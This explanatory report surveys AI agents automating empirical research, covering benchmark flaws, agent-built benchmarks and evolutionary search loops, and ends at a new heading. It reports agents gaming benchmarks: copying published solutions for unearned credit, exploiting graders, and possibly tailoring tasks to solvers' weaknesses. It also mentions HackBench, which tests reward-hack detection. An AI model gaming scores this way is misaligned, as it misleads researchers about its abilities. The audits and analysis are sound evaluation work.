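# Automating empirical research on AI and software systems: what people still do and how far the results can be trusted

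## The stages of an empirical study and what AI agents do in them

Empirical research on AI and software systems answers questions by running programs, measuring what they do and observing the people who build and use them. A study might compare two scheduling algorithms on the same batch of jobs, or test whether a new coding tool helps the programmers who adopt it. Researchers used to write the code for such studies, run it and read the results themselves. They now delegate much of this work to research agents, AI systems that plan and carry out research steps by writing code, running it and reading the output. A research agent is typically a large language model with access to tools such as a command line.

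AI systems quickly became good at the routine parts of empirical research. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model receives the code and data of a published paper and has to reproduce the results by rerunning the code. According to *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Rerunning a study is much easier than designing one, because someone has already chosen the question, the metric and the code.

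### Five stages of a systems study

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual course of research on systems performance into five stages: problem formulation, evaluation framework, solution, evaluation and write-up. This research tries to make databases, networks and other infrastructure software faster or cheaper, and a project typically takes weeks or months. One of the paper's own cases illustrates the stages. Cloud providers rent out spare machines, called spot instances, at a discount, but can take them back at short notice. A customer with a deadline wants to use as many spot instances as possible and still finish on time.

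Problem formulation turns a general wish into a precise problem statement, such as "minimise the cost of the job, subject to never missing the deadline". The rest of the project depends on this statement. An agent can search the literature or suggest problems, but in Cheng and colleagues' method the researcher chooses the problem.

Researchers build an evaluation framework to test solutions. It consists of either the real system or a simulator that approximates it, plus workloads, which are recorded or invented patterns of demand. For the spot-instance problem, a simulator could replay a record of when cheap machines were available and add up what each scheduling policy would have cost. A coding agent can write much of this simulator. Somebody still has to decide whether it resembles the cloud closely enough, and Cheng and colleagues concede that it is hard to build simulators of complex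 systems that are both inexpensive and faithful.

In the solution stage the researcher designs an algorithm, here a rule for when to wait for a cheap machine and when to pay full price. In the evaluation stage the researcher implements the rule, runs it on the workloads and compares it with a baseline, usually the best existing method. If the rule does no better, the researcher designs another.

Agents have taken over this cycle of proposing and evaluating solutions. The agent writes a candidate, an evaluator (code, a simulator or a model) runs and scores it, and the agent uses the score to guide its next attempt. The researcher may watch and give advice, or leave the loop running until the budget is used up.

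Agents can draft and rephrase text when the findings are written up, but that saves less time than one might expect. *Empirical software research in the age of AI* (Spinellis, 2026) reports a keynote in which Emerson Murphy-Hill, a researcher at Microsoft, warned that authors must do substantial work to check the suggestions, choose among them and "apply taste". Murphy-Hill also found AI useful for discussing a paper under review, but not as a substitute for the human reviewer, and observed that reviews written with its help tend to take longer and be more positive.

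Cheng and colleagues estimate that the automated stages, solution and evaluation, take up roughly 40% of total research time. The figure comes from a pilot survey of 31 PhD students in systems research at one US university, who estimated the share of effort they spend on each part of a project. Algorithm design came to 21.5% and evaluation to 20.1%. The figure is only a rough indication, because it relies on the recollections of a small group, and students may well spend less time choosing problems than their supervisors do.

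Even taken at face value, it limits how much automating these two stages could speed up research. If an agent cut the time for both to zero and nothing else changed, a project would still take 58.4% of its former time, so research would go about 1.7 times as fast. A larger gain would have to come from speeding up the stages that people still do, or from better solutions.

Cheng and colleagues argue that their approach makes the remaining stages neither harder nor easier, but this seems too generous. They also warn that generated solutions are only as strong as their evaluators, and recommend robust verification and diverse test sets. An evaluator that was good enough for a dozen hand-made candidates may not be good enough for hundreds of automatic ones. Strengthening it takes time and is part of building the evaluation framework, a stage that their method does not automate.

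### Logs, interviews and labelled data

Much empirical work aims to describe or explain something rather than find a better algorithm. Researchers may want to know why a service fails on Monday mornings, what developers think of a tool, or which kinds of bug are most common.

Log analysis starts from records that already exist. A system log is the record that running software writes of its own events, and a transcript is the full record of an agent's run, including its instructions, commands and outputs. An agent can write queries that find a pattern in millions of log lines. A scanner, which is a language model that reads transcripts and flags or classifies their contents, can cover more of them than any team could. In a study of how people use its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic had a model read each session's transcript and assign the session to one of nine kinds of work. The researchers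 then compared the labels with telemetry, the usage data that the software collects automatically. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes. This is a useful check on that label, but it doesn't measure how many coding sessions the model gave a different label, and telemetry is less useful for checking a label such as "planning".

Surveys and interviews can collect information that usage logs leave out. Anthropic (2026) launched a survey in April 2026 to accompany its machine-labelled usage data, because usage sessions could not show how people thought AI was changing their work or what they wanted from it. An agent can draft the questionnaire, interview a participant by chat, follow up on the answers and sort the replies into themes. A researcher can also replace the participant with a synthetic respondent, a language model that answers in a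 person's place. *Generative AI and Empirical Software Engineering* (Treude and Storey, 2025) lists both sorting qualitative data and simulating users among the promising uses of AI in research. Simulation saves time and money, but only data from real people can show whether the simulated answers resemble theirs.

Labelling applies the same sorting to software artefacts such as source code, bug reports, code reviews, messages attached to code changes, and forum posts. Treude and Storey cite a 2022 meta-analysis that identified over 3,000 papers mining such material. Counting security bugs, for example, requires deciding which bug reports describe a security problem, and an agent can now read each report and assign the category. Treude and Storey recommend giving this work to agents and leaving the higher-level interpretation to researchers. They also note that AI tools now write many of the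 artefacts, which complicates such studies. A researcher studying how developers explain their changes may be using one model to label explanations that another model wrote.

### Constructs, proxy metrics and validity

Every study described so far counts something easy to count in place of something hard to observe. Suppose researchers at a company ask, "Does tool X make developers more productive?" Productivity is the construct, the property that the study wants to know about. The researchers cannot observe it directly, so they count how many code changes each developer merges per week. A merged change is one that has passed review and entered the shared code. The count is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. Fifty developers start using tool X in March, and their average rises from four merged changes a week to six. The researchers would like to conclude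 that the tool made them more productive. Four things can go wrong in reaching that conclusion, and methodologists have a name for the absence of each.

Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures what it is said to measure. If tool X tends to split one piece of work into several small changes, the number of changes goes up even though the developers deliver the same work as before. Treude and Storey argue that AI has made construct validity in particular less certain, because the old constructs are no longer clearly defined. When a developer describes a feature in English and a model writes it, it is unclear what counts as "coding" and who counts as the "developer". A count that was an acceptable proxy for human output some years ago may now mostly reflect how many agents a person has running.

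Internal validity is the degree to which an observed effect is due to the claimed cause. A product launch in April may have led everyone to merge more, or the fifty may have been volunteers who were already keen and speeding up. The usual remedy is to choose at random who gets the tool and compare the two groups over the same weeks.

Even a well-controlled experiment may have low external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions studied. Fifty web developers at one firm, for example, may be a poor guide to people who maintain aircraft software. Treude and Storey warn that findings can also become obsolete as the models change, and the version of tool X in the study may no longer be available by the time the results are published.

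Conclusion validity is how sound the statistical inference from the data is. Weekly counts vary a lot, and a handful of very active developers can shift an average. If three developers account for the whole rise from four to six, the data provide almost no evidence about the other forty-seven.

In the spot-instance study, the construct is what a policy would cost on a real cloud, and the proxy metric is its cost in the simulator.

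An agent can count merged changes, fit the regression and draw the chart within minutes, and the code will run without errors whether or not merged changes have anything to do with productivity. A measure also tends to stop tracking its construct once someone optimises it (Goodhart's law), and automation increases this risk because a search loop optimises its score hundreds of times in an afternoon.

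### How far automation has gone, by the laboratories' own measures

The companies that build the most capable agents also use them for their own research, and in September 2026 two of these companies published figures on how much they do so. Each company chose its own definition, collected its own data and rated products it sells.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under a person's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and they make the final decisions about scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. To measure how often agents succeed, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had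 assigned, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention.

Two details weaken this evidence for the claim. A task of four to eight hours takes at most one working day, which is shorter than the few days in the definition of the intern. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, many of which were probably open-ended research.

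OpenAI also sorted its agents' output, using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the text the agents produced. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues, who leave the choice of problem to people, but it is weak evidence because a decision about what to study takes far fewer words than the code that follows from it.

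In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic rated its research and development tasks on another Epoch AI scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of work under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so people still closely directed at least 64% of it. None reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company derived the ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages.

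The two companies' results measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. If an agent does nearly everything but needs one correction, OpenAI counts that as an intervention, while Anthropic could count it as work that Claude led.

Counts of agent time have the same problem. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) found that interactive agents there worked six hours for each hour an employee worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include that waiting, the agents were active for only about 1.2 of them.

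Outsiders have had little evidence against which to check any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the available evidence as depending almost fully on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report and judged that a survey of model use offered little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

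The most substantial update since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR interviewed staff and had access to internal data, including results for unreleased models. It assessed how fast the models were improving rather than what share of the work AI does. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the main estimate as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, also with wide uncertainty, and found that Anthropic's researchers used the models mainly as assistants. In informal Slack polls, some employees had put their own speed-up as high as twelve times. Individual and laboratory speed-ups are not directly comparable, but the gap is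 a reason for caution about self-reports.

METR cautioned that the benchmark index behind its estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Readers also cannot retrace the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said they were meant to avoid giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. He promised the company's own analysis in the coming weeks.

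## Choosing the question and building the benchmark

Cheng and colleagues leave the choice of research question to the researcher, but others propose giving agents a part in it. Pereira, Mendez and Baldassarre (2025), in *Towards AI Agents Supported Research Problem Formulation*, argue that much software engineering research has little practical relevance because researchers formulate their problems poorly. They add agents to Lean Research Inception, an existing method for testing a research problem before work begins. The researcher drafts the problem on a board with seven fields, such as context, evidence and research questions, and revises it in a workshop with practitioners. The participants then rate its value, feasibility and applicability, and the team decides whether to go ahead, change the problem or drop it.

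An agent could help at each step by searching the literature to fill in the board, bringing examples to the workshop, looking for inconsistencies in the draft, and simulating how a technical lead or a product manager would rate the problem. Pereira and colleagues assessed the idea only by describing a scenario, in which a team has trouble with machine learning code that is hard to maintain. They did not test whether agents lead to better questions, and they call for empirical studies. The simulated ratings look like the weakest part, because the method is meant to bring in what practitioners know from experience, and a simulated product manager can only draw on what the model has read.

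The evidence is much better for the next step, building the benchmark. Researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to measure how well a model or tool performs some kind of work. Several groups have had agents build benchmarks and then checked the results.

### The decisions behind a benchmark

Suppose a researcher wants to compare tools that repair bugs automatically. The construct is the ability to fix real bugs. The researcher has to choose source material, such as the public histories of Java projects, which record each bug fix. To turn a fix into a task, the researcher gives the solver the program as it was before the fix, and perhaps the bug report, but not the fix itself. The grader could be a set of tests that fail on the buggy program and pass on the repaired one. The benchmark also needs a reference solution, an answer known to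 be correct, which here is the developers' own fix. If the reference solution passes, the task is solvable and the grader accepts at least one correct answer.

Each decision involves smaller ones. For example, *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) describes a specification that asks for bugs from "popular" projects. The paper's system required at least 100 stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub add to projects to bookmark them. A minimum of 1,000 would have been just as reasonable and would have selected different bugs.

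A reference solution offers limited protection. The grader may still reject other correct answers, or accept wrong ones.

### Defects in benchmarks that people checked

Benchmarks that experts built or vetted have contained both kinds of grading error. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The solver receives an issue description and the code, and its change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and remove the defective ones. Three engineers reviewed each task independently.

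OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked the problems they reported. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For instance, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One such task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

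The 138 tasks were not a random sample, and models are more likely to fail a flawed task. About 82 of them were flawed, which is 16% of the full benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, leaving about 95 tasks unsolved. Flawed tasks could account for much of that gap, though not exactly, because models do solve some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by information from its training data. For some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

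OpenAI has since withdrawn that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents then ran tests and read the code, and a researcher made the final judgement on each task, finding 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their labels marked 249 as broken. Agents could therefore do much of the audit, but they undercounted tasks whose tests check too little. This was the problem engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review put the figure at 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both counts of broken tasks may be too low.

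Tests that check too little raise scores by letting incomplete fixes pass. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at most 70% are sound, so broken tasks that the best model passed must make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Researchers therefore cannot correct the score by assuming that every defect lowers it.

### Building tasks from a written specification

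Agent-built benchmarks have to be compared with this record. Bouzenia and Pradel have the researcher decide what the benchmark should measure and leave the more laborious work of building it to agents. The researcher writes a specification, averaging about 1,300 words in their experiments, that describes the tasks, where they should come from and what counts as a correct answer. A language model turns the specification into search rules and a construction plan, and a second model checks both against it. Some agents then search for suitable material while others turn it into runnable tasks.

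After each stage of construction, the system reruns the agent's scripts in a fresh container (a clean, isolated software environment). Of the 198 tasks that the agents eventually completed, 108 had failed at least one rerun, most often because the build depended on something the agent had installed or left behind. An agent's report that a task works is therefore poor evidence that it will work on another machine.

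Search and construction took an average of 36 minutes and $0.79 in model fees per task. Bouzenia and Pradel automatically checked every task for seven properties, including whether it had a real source, met the conditions in the specification, could be built and produced the expected result. Of BenchMeUp's 198 tasks, 180 passed, compared with 10 of 200 from Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, working from the same specifications. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Codex, which ran on the cheap model that BenchMeUp uses only for construction, while BenchMeUp's planning and searching ran on the much stronger Claude Opus 5. Still, Codex's largest single loss was at the build check, where only 30 of its 91 complete tasks passed, and rerunning in a fresh container is designed to prevent that failure.

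A task can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 tasks by hand and found three that were invalid. In two, the agent had written its own, incorrect description of the problem instead of using the original report. In the third, the test exercised code unrelated to the reported issue. The overall check command in six tasks also missed special cases, and could accept a patch that only marked the failing test as one to skip. They recommend inspecting a sample of tasks before using such a benchmark. They also acknowledge that their specifications may have been unusually easy for the system to process, because they knew how it worked.

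### AutoBenchmark, where the agent can choose what to measure

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) also let the agent choose what the benchmark measures. They consider building a benchmark a harder test of a research agent than improving a metric that someone else has fixed. In their system, AutoBenchmark, an agent builds a benchmark of ten tasks for evaluating other research agents and revises it over ten iterations. The paper also introduces HackBench, which tests whether models can find reward hacking in transcripts.

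Each iteration begins with a proposal, for which the research agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, writes down what the benchmark should measure, compares at least three designs, and collects and stores its sources. It then writes the tasks, including the instructions, the evidence for the solver, the grading criteria and a reference solution. The agent can't run the benchmark itself, so the surrounding software runs each reference solution through the real grader and sends the benchmark back for repair if it scores less than 0.9 out of 1.

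Two solvers, Muse Spark itself and a smaller Meta model called Muse Glimmer, then attempt every task once. A model grades their answers against the criteria. Each solver's score is its average over the ten tasks, from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean a harder benchmark.

Five judges, each a separate session of Muse Spark, review the benchmark without seeing one another's verdicts:

- **Construct validity:** the tasks measure the claimed ability rather than a side effect or a quirk of the evaluator.
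- **Correctness:** the reference answers and scoring are right, and nothing leaks the answers.
- **Feasibility:** a stronger agent could solve the tasks with the evidence and resources supplied.
- **Usefulness:** progress on the benchmark would carry over to real scientific work or reveal something valuable about research agents.
- **Overall:** the design has no serious faults and would be credible in a publication.

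The software takes the versions that pass all five reviews and selects the one on which Muse Spark scored lowest. The next iteration revises that version. The agent could exploit this rule by writing tasks that target the two solvers' weaknesses, so an additional judge checks whether an independent author would have made each revision without seeing the solvers' answers. Li and colleagues also use two other solvers, whose results the research agent never sees. Nvidia's Nemotron attempts every version, and Claude Opus 5 attempts the selected one.

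### Why a low score is not enough

Solvers score badly when a benchmark is hard, but also when a task is impossible, evidence is missing or the grader rejects correct answers. An agent that only had to make solvers fail could write impossible tasks. In one of the runs by Li and colleagues, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but failed the feasibility review. The loop returned to the third version, and the eighth version scored 43.5 and passed all five reviews.

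The judges also caught defects that make a benchmark too easy. In one version, notes in the evidence files gave away the answers. One note stated that a table lacked the comparisons a reviewer had requested, which the solver was supposed to work out. Another version used textbook programming bugs, such as forgetting to reset the gradients between training steps, which the solvers had probably memorised. A score near 100 would not have been enough to tell these defects apart, and they need different fixes. The agent has to remove the notes in the first case and find less familiar bugs in the second.

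Some defects may not affect the score. One benchmark cited a chapter of a causal inference textbook that the agent had never retrieved. The file stored as the source was the home page of a school of public health.

### What human direction changed

Li and colleagues compared four levels of human direction. At the first and lowest level, the agent received only general rules and chose its own subject. At the second, a person stated in one sentence what the benchmark should target. At the third, the agent received a detailed brief with a curated list of sources, and the fourth added advice between iterations.

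The one-sentence and detailed briefs were both tried on two benchmarks. In Rebuttal Bench, the task is to judge whether a paper's authors have really answered a reviewer's criticism. Graveyard Bench tests whether an agent will propose research ideas that earlier studies have refuted. The table shows how the two solvers outside the loop scored on the selected versions.

| Benchmark and direction | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
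|---|---:|---:|
| Agent's own choice, no direction | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench, one sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench, detailed brief and sources | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench, one sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench, detailed brief and sources | 52 | 84.4 |

Without direction, the agent produced a benchmark that Claude Opus 5 solved almost completely. The detailed brief made Rebuttal Bench much harder for both models. On Graveyard Bench, it changed Nemotron's score a lot but lowered Claude Opus 5's by only 6.3 points. With ten tasks, going from full marks to zero on a single task lowers the score by ten points, so a 6.3-point drop could easily be chance.

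Li and colleagues tested the effect of human advice while an agent built a third benchmark, SilentTrain Bench, in which agents fix bugs that make a model train badly without causing an error message. The first five versions were too easy, with Muse Spark scoring above 92. At the sixth iteration, the researchers split the run into two branches. One continued unaided, while in the other a person told the agent building the benchmark to give solvers a task lasting several hours, use complete code files instead of excerpts, and grade repairs by testing how the program behaved. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best version from the guided branch and 88.1 on the best from the unaided one. Nemotron scored 48.8 and 83.8 respectively.

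This is the cleanest comparison in the study, because the agent, construct and source material were the same in both branches. The agent lacked a way to turn a reasonable idea into demanding tasks. The person gave no advice about what to measure, so the comparison doesn't show that agents need a person to choose the question. The researchers split only one run, though, and another unaided continuation might have done better or worse.

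### How far the AutoBenchmark results can be trusted

These results call for caution because there were few tasks and each solver attempted each task only once. The undirected condition was also a single run in which the agent picked its own subject, so the difference between 98.0 and 65.9 for Claude Opus 5 reflects a change of subject as well as a change in how much direction the agent received. Comparing the two versions of Rebuttal Bench, where the scores were 83.1 and 65.9, is safer. But the detailed brief came with curated sources, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

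A more serious problem is that Muse Spark proposed the tasks, solved them, graded the answers and reviewed the benchmark. The scores of Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 provide an independent check on difficulty but not on the answer key, because those scores depend on the key that Muse Spark wrote.

In one example task from Rebuttal Bench, the reviewer of a neuroscience paper said they were satisfied after reading the authors' reply. The solver is not allowed to treat this as proof that the reviewer's concerns were resolved. According to the answer key, the authors had partly resolved two of the concerns and had not resolved the third. This design is defensible, since reviewers sometimes accept weak evidence. But a solver that agrees with the reviewer on all three points loses more than a third of the marks, and the key may be wrong. Some of the benchmark's difficulty may come from disagreement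 between Muse Spark and a specialist in the field.

The example from Graveyard Bench has a different fault. Li and colleagues explain that each task gives the solver a neutral research goal, withholds the refuted idea and requires ten hypotheses. But the task they print names the idea, which is to give farming households lockable boxes for pesticides to prevent self-poisoning. It also includes the trial that found no benefit and a warning that a plausible mechanism does not outweigh a large trial with a null result. The solver then has to say whether the idea has been refuted. This tests whether an agent can read a trial report, and an agent could do that well while still proposing one dead-end idea after another. If the task passed the construct validity review, the judge missed an obvious mismatch between the task and the claim.

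Adding a second judge model would help only if the two models make different mistakes. *AutoSciBench* (2026) had two models rate scientific benchmarks, and both gave higher average scores to those generated by agents than to those curated by people. The two models also ranked the benchmarks similarly, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.87. This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from one model's taste, but both judges could share a preference for material written by models. Li and colleagues found such a preference in a separate experiment on writing, where unadapted model judges undervalued expert human prose relative to fluent text from models.

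The AutoBenchmark results are therefore fairly good evidence that specific human direction can make a benchmark harder, but much weaker evidence that it makes the benchmark more valid. To show that, people who know the subject would have to check the tasks and answer keys.

### Checking whether solvers need the intended skill

A benchmark with correct tasks and a correct answer key can still fail to measure a skill if agents can score well without using it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines protocol validity as the requirement that the intended ability remain necessary for earning the score. The protocol includes everything that affects a run, such as the files an agent can open, its web access, the feedback it gets and how the grader works.

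To show that a score is misleading, an auditor has to establish that the protocol exposed a shortcut, that the agent's run made use of it or the grader otherwise gave unearned credit, and that this affected the score. An answer file within the agent's reach is a weakness in the benchmark, but it doesn't invalidate a run in which the agent ignored it. Where possible, Shao and colleagues also measure the size of the effect as

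G = S_exploit − S_intended,

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. In one test, an agent had to work out from data which variables cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that used this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it, so G was 0.621. The method had learned almost nothing about causation from the data, yet its code looked like an ordinary solution.

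Shao and colleagues had a language model audit 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. The worst result was for Frontier Science, a benchmark from OpenAI, where 331 of 494 transcripts (67%) had a misleading score. In most of these runs, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. Searching the literature is normal in research, so this is a problem only because the benchmark is supposed to measure independent derivation. All 494 transcripts came from successful attempts, out of 960 attempts in total, so the 67% is the share of passes that were misleading, not the share of all attempts in which agents took a shortcut.

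The rates for most other benchmarks were far lower, and several had no such cases. The rates are hard to compare because, for five of the benchmarks, the researchers examined only transcripts that already looked suspicious. When people labelled 53 Frontier Science transcripts by hand, they found that the auditing model had missed nine of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two transcripts, so the figure for that benchmark may be too low. In the five cases where Shao and colleagues could calculate G, it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. The highest value came from a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. These cases were selected, and one was built for the purpose, so they show how large the distortion can be but can't be used to estimate its usual size.

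Some of these shortcuts became visible only when an agent used them, so reading the tasks before release would not have revealed them all. A more capable agent may also find shortcuts that earlier agents missed. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the audit whenever the tasks, the agents, the software around them or the scoring changes.

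## Running experiments in an automated search loop

If a benchmark or simulator can score candidate solutions automatically, an agent can take over the cycle of proposing and evaluating them. Cheng and colleagues call this approach AI-Driven Research for Systems when the candidates are algorithms for infrastructure software.

Their loop has five components. A prompt generator writes the instructions for each attempt, and a solution generator has a language model write the program. An evaluator scores the program, storage keeps it, and a solution selector chooses which stored programs the next attempt should build on. One run goes as follows:

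1. The researcher supplies a problem description, a starting program, an evaluator with test workloads, and a budget. The starting program goes into storage.
2. The selector picks one or more programs from storage.
3. The prompt generator combines the problem description with these programs, their scores and any feedback on them.
4. The solution generator sends the prompt to a language model, which returns a new or modified program.
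5. The evaluator runs the program on the workloads and calculates its score. It can add feedback, such as an error message or a list of the workloads that went badly.
6. Storage records the program, its output, its score and the feedback.
7. The loop goes back to step 2, unless the score is high enough, the budget has run out or the researcher stops it. The researcher then takes the best program found.

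Researchers can also run a slower outer loop, in which they read the candidates and add advice to later prompts.

Much depends on how step 2 selects programs. A selector that always picks the top program will keep refining one idea and may get stuck on it, while one that picks at random wastes most of the budget. Cheng and colleagues tested three open-source tools that select programs differently. All three keep separate populations of programs, or "islands", so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. OpenEvolve, which reimplements Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, mixes high-scoring programs with random ones. GEPA keeps programs that do best on particular test cases, even if their average score is mediocre. ShinkaEvolve favours programs unlike the others, and every ten iterations it has a model summarise what has worked so far.

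### Balancing load across experts

One case study comes from running large language models. Some of these models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. The operator spreads the experts over many processors (GPUs). Some experts are used much more than others, so their GPUs are overloaded while the rest sit idle. A load balancer makes extra copies of the heavily used experts and chooses a GPU for each copy. It has to run again whenever demand shifts, so it needs to be fast as well as accurate.

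Cheng and colleagues measured accuracy with a balance factor,

B = average load per GPU ÷ highest load on any GPU,

which is 1 when the load is perfectly even. The evaluator was a simulator of 168 lines that replayed changes in demand. Its score gave equal weight to B and to a term that rises as the balancer gets faster.

The search started from a public program by the AI company DeepSeek. The program sorts the experts by load and assigns each one in turn to the least busy GPU that has room. It took 693 milliseconds and reached a balance factor of 0.66, which means the busiest GPU had about one and a half times the average load. The researchers also had access to private code from an unnamed AI laboratory, which reached the same balance in 19.5 milliseconds.

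The first large gain came from replacing the one-at-a-time loop with operations that handle all the experts together. The second came from assigning experts to GPUs in a zigzag pattern. Suppose there are four GPUs and eight experts, with loads from 8 down to 1. The program assigns the first four experts in order and the next four in reverse, so the GPUs receive 8+1, 7+2, 6+3 and 5+4. Each GPU has a load of 9, and the program doesn't have to search for the least busy one.

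The zigzag pattern didn't help at first and sometimes made the balance worse. It helped only when later candidates used it in several stages of the algorithm. A selector that kept only immediate improvements might have discarded it. Many other iterations went into deciding how many copies of each expert to make, and the search ended up with the obvious rule of copying only the overloaded ones.

The final program took 1.51 milliseconds with the same balance, making it 13 times faster than the private code and about 460 times faster than the starting program. This is a real engineering gain, but probably not a new idea. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an October version of the same research in which the best program took 3.7 milliseconds, explained that the private code already used the zigzag pattern. The models are unlikely to have seen that code, so the loop seems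 to have found the pattern independently and then implemented it better than the engineers had.

### Ten case studies and their costs

In December, Cheng and colleagues reported results for ten tasks. They tried each of the three tools with two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and ran each of the six combinations three times. Each run had 100 iterations, took one to eight hours and cost at most $30. These figures exclude the time the researchers spent preparing the problem, which ranged from a few hours to a few days.

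The "reported gain" in the table comes from the paper's summary of the ten tasks. The last two columns use the repeated runs to show how many of the six combinations beat the human-designed solution on average, and how far the best of the six averages was above or below that solution.

| Task | Time and cost per run | Reported gain | Combinations that beat the human solution | Best average |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
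| Repair faulty network measurements | 8 h, $15 | 11.8% better repair | 6 of 6 | 16% better |
| Place models on shared GPUs | 1 h, $15 | 20.9% cheaper | 6 of 6 | 20% better |
| Reorder a table for a language model | 1 h, $20 | 3.9 times faster | 6 of 6 | 5% better |
| Schedule database transactions offline | 2 h, $20 | 60% better | 6 of 6 | 56% better |
| Spot instances, several regions | 3 h, $25 | 26% cheaper | 6 of 6 | 14% better |
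| Control network congestion | 1 h, $15 | 49% shorter queue | 5 of 6 | 67% better |
| Spot instances, one region | 5 h, $30 | 7% higher savings | 2 of 6 | 6% better |
| Balance load across experts | 5 h, $15 | 13 times faster | 1 of 6 | 6% better |
| Send data between clouds (Cloudcast) | 1 h, $15 | None | 0 of 6 | 10% worse |
| Improve a team of AI agents | 2 h, $15 | 7% better | 0 of 6 | 12% worse |

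On five tasks, the loop's solution beat the baseline with every tool and model the researchers used, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But two of the baselines were designed for different problems. Nobody had published a policy for using spot instances (the discounted cloud machines described earlier) in several regions, so the researchers adapted one designed for a single region. In offline transaction scheduling, the program has the whole batch of database operations before it chooses their order. Cheng and colleagues compared the loop's solution with an algorithm for the harder online version, where the program has to choose quickly and without having all the operations. The wins on the other three tasks are more convincing because the baselines were published solutions to the same problem.

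For online scheduling, the loop started from a random order and arrived at the published algorithm, but did not improve on it. That algorithm repeatedly samples a few waiting transactions and picks the one that adds least to the total time. Cheng and colleagues think the model probably learned the algorithm from the paper that introduced it. The result shows that the loop can turn a known idea into working code, but not that it can discover a new one.

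The task in Cloudcast is to send the same data from one cloud region to several others as cheaply as possible. The loop produced a strategy that sends one copy to an inexpensive region and duplicates it there. This cost 31% less than sending every copy separately, but only came close to the published solution.

The October list also included a failure that the later one omits. In a task on compressing a model's weights, Cheng and colleagues got a compression rate similar to the existing method's, but the compressed model was 14.2% worse at predicting text.

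### Where the headline gains and the repeated runs disagree

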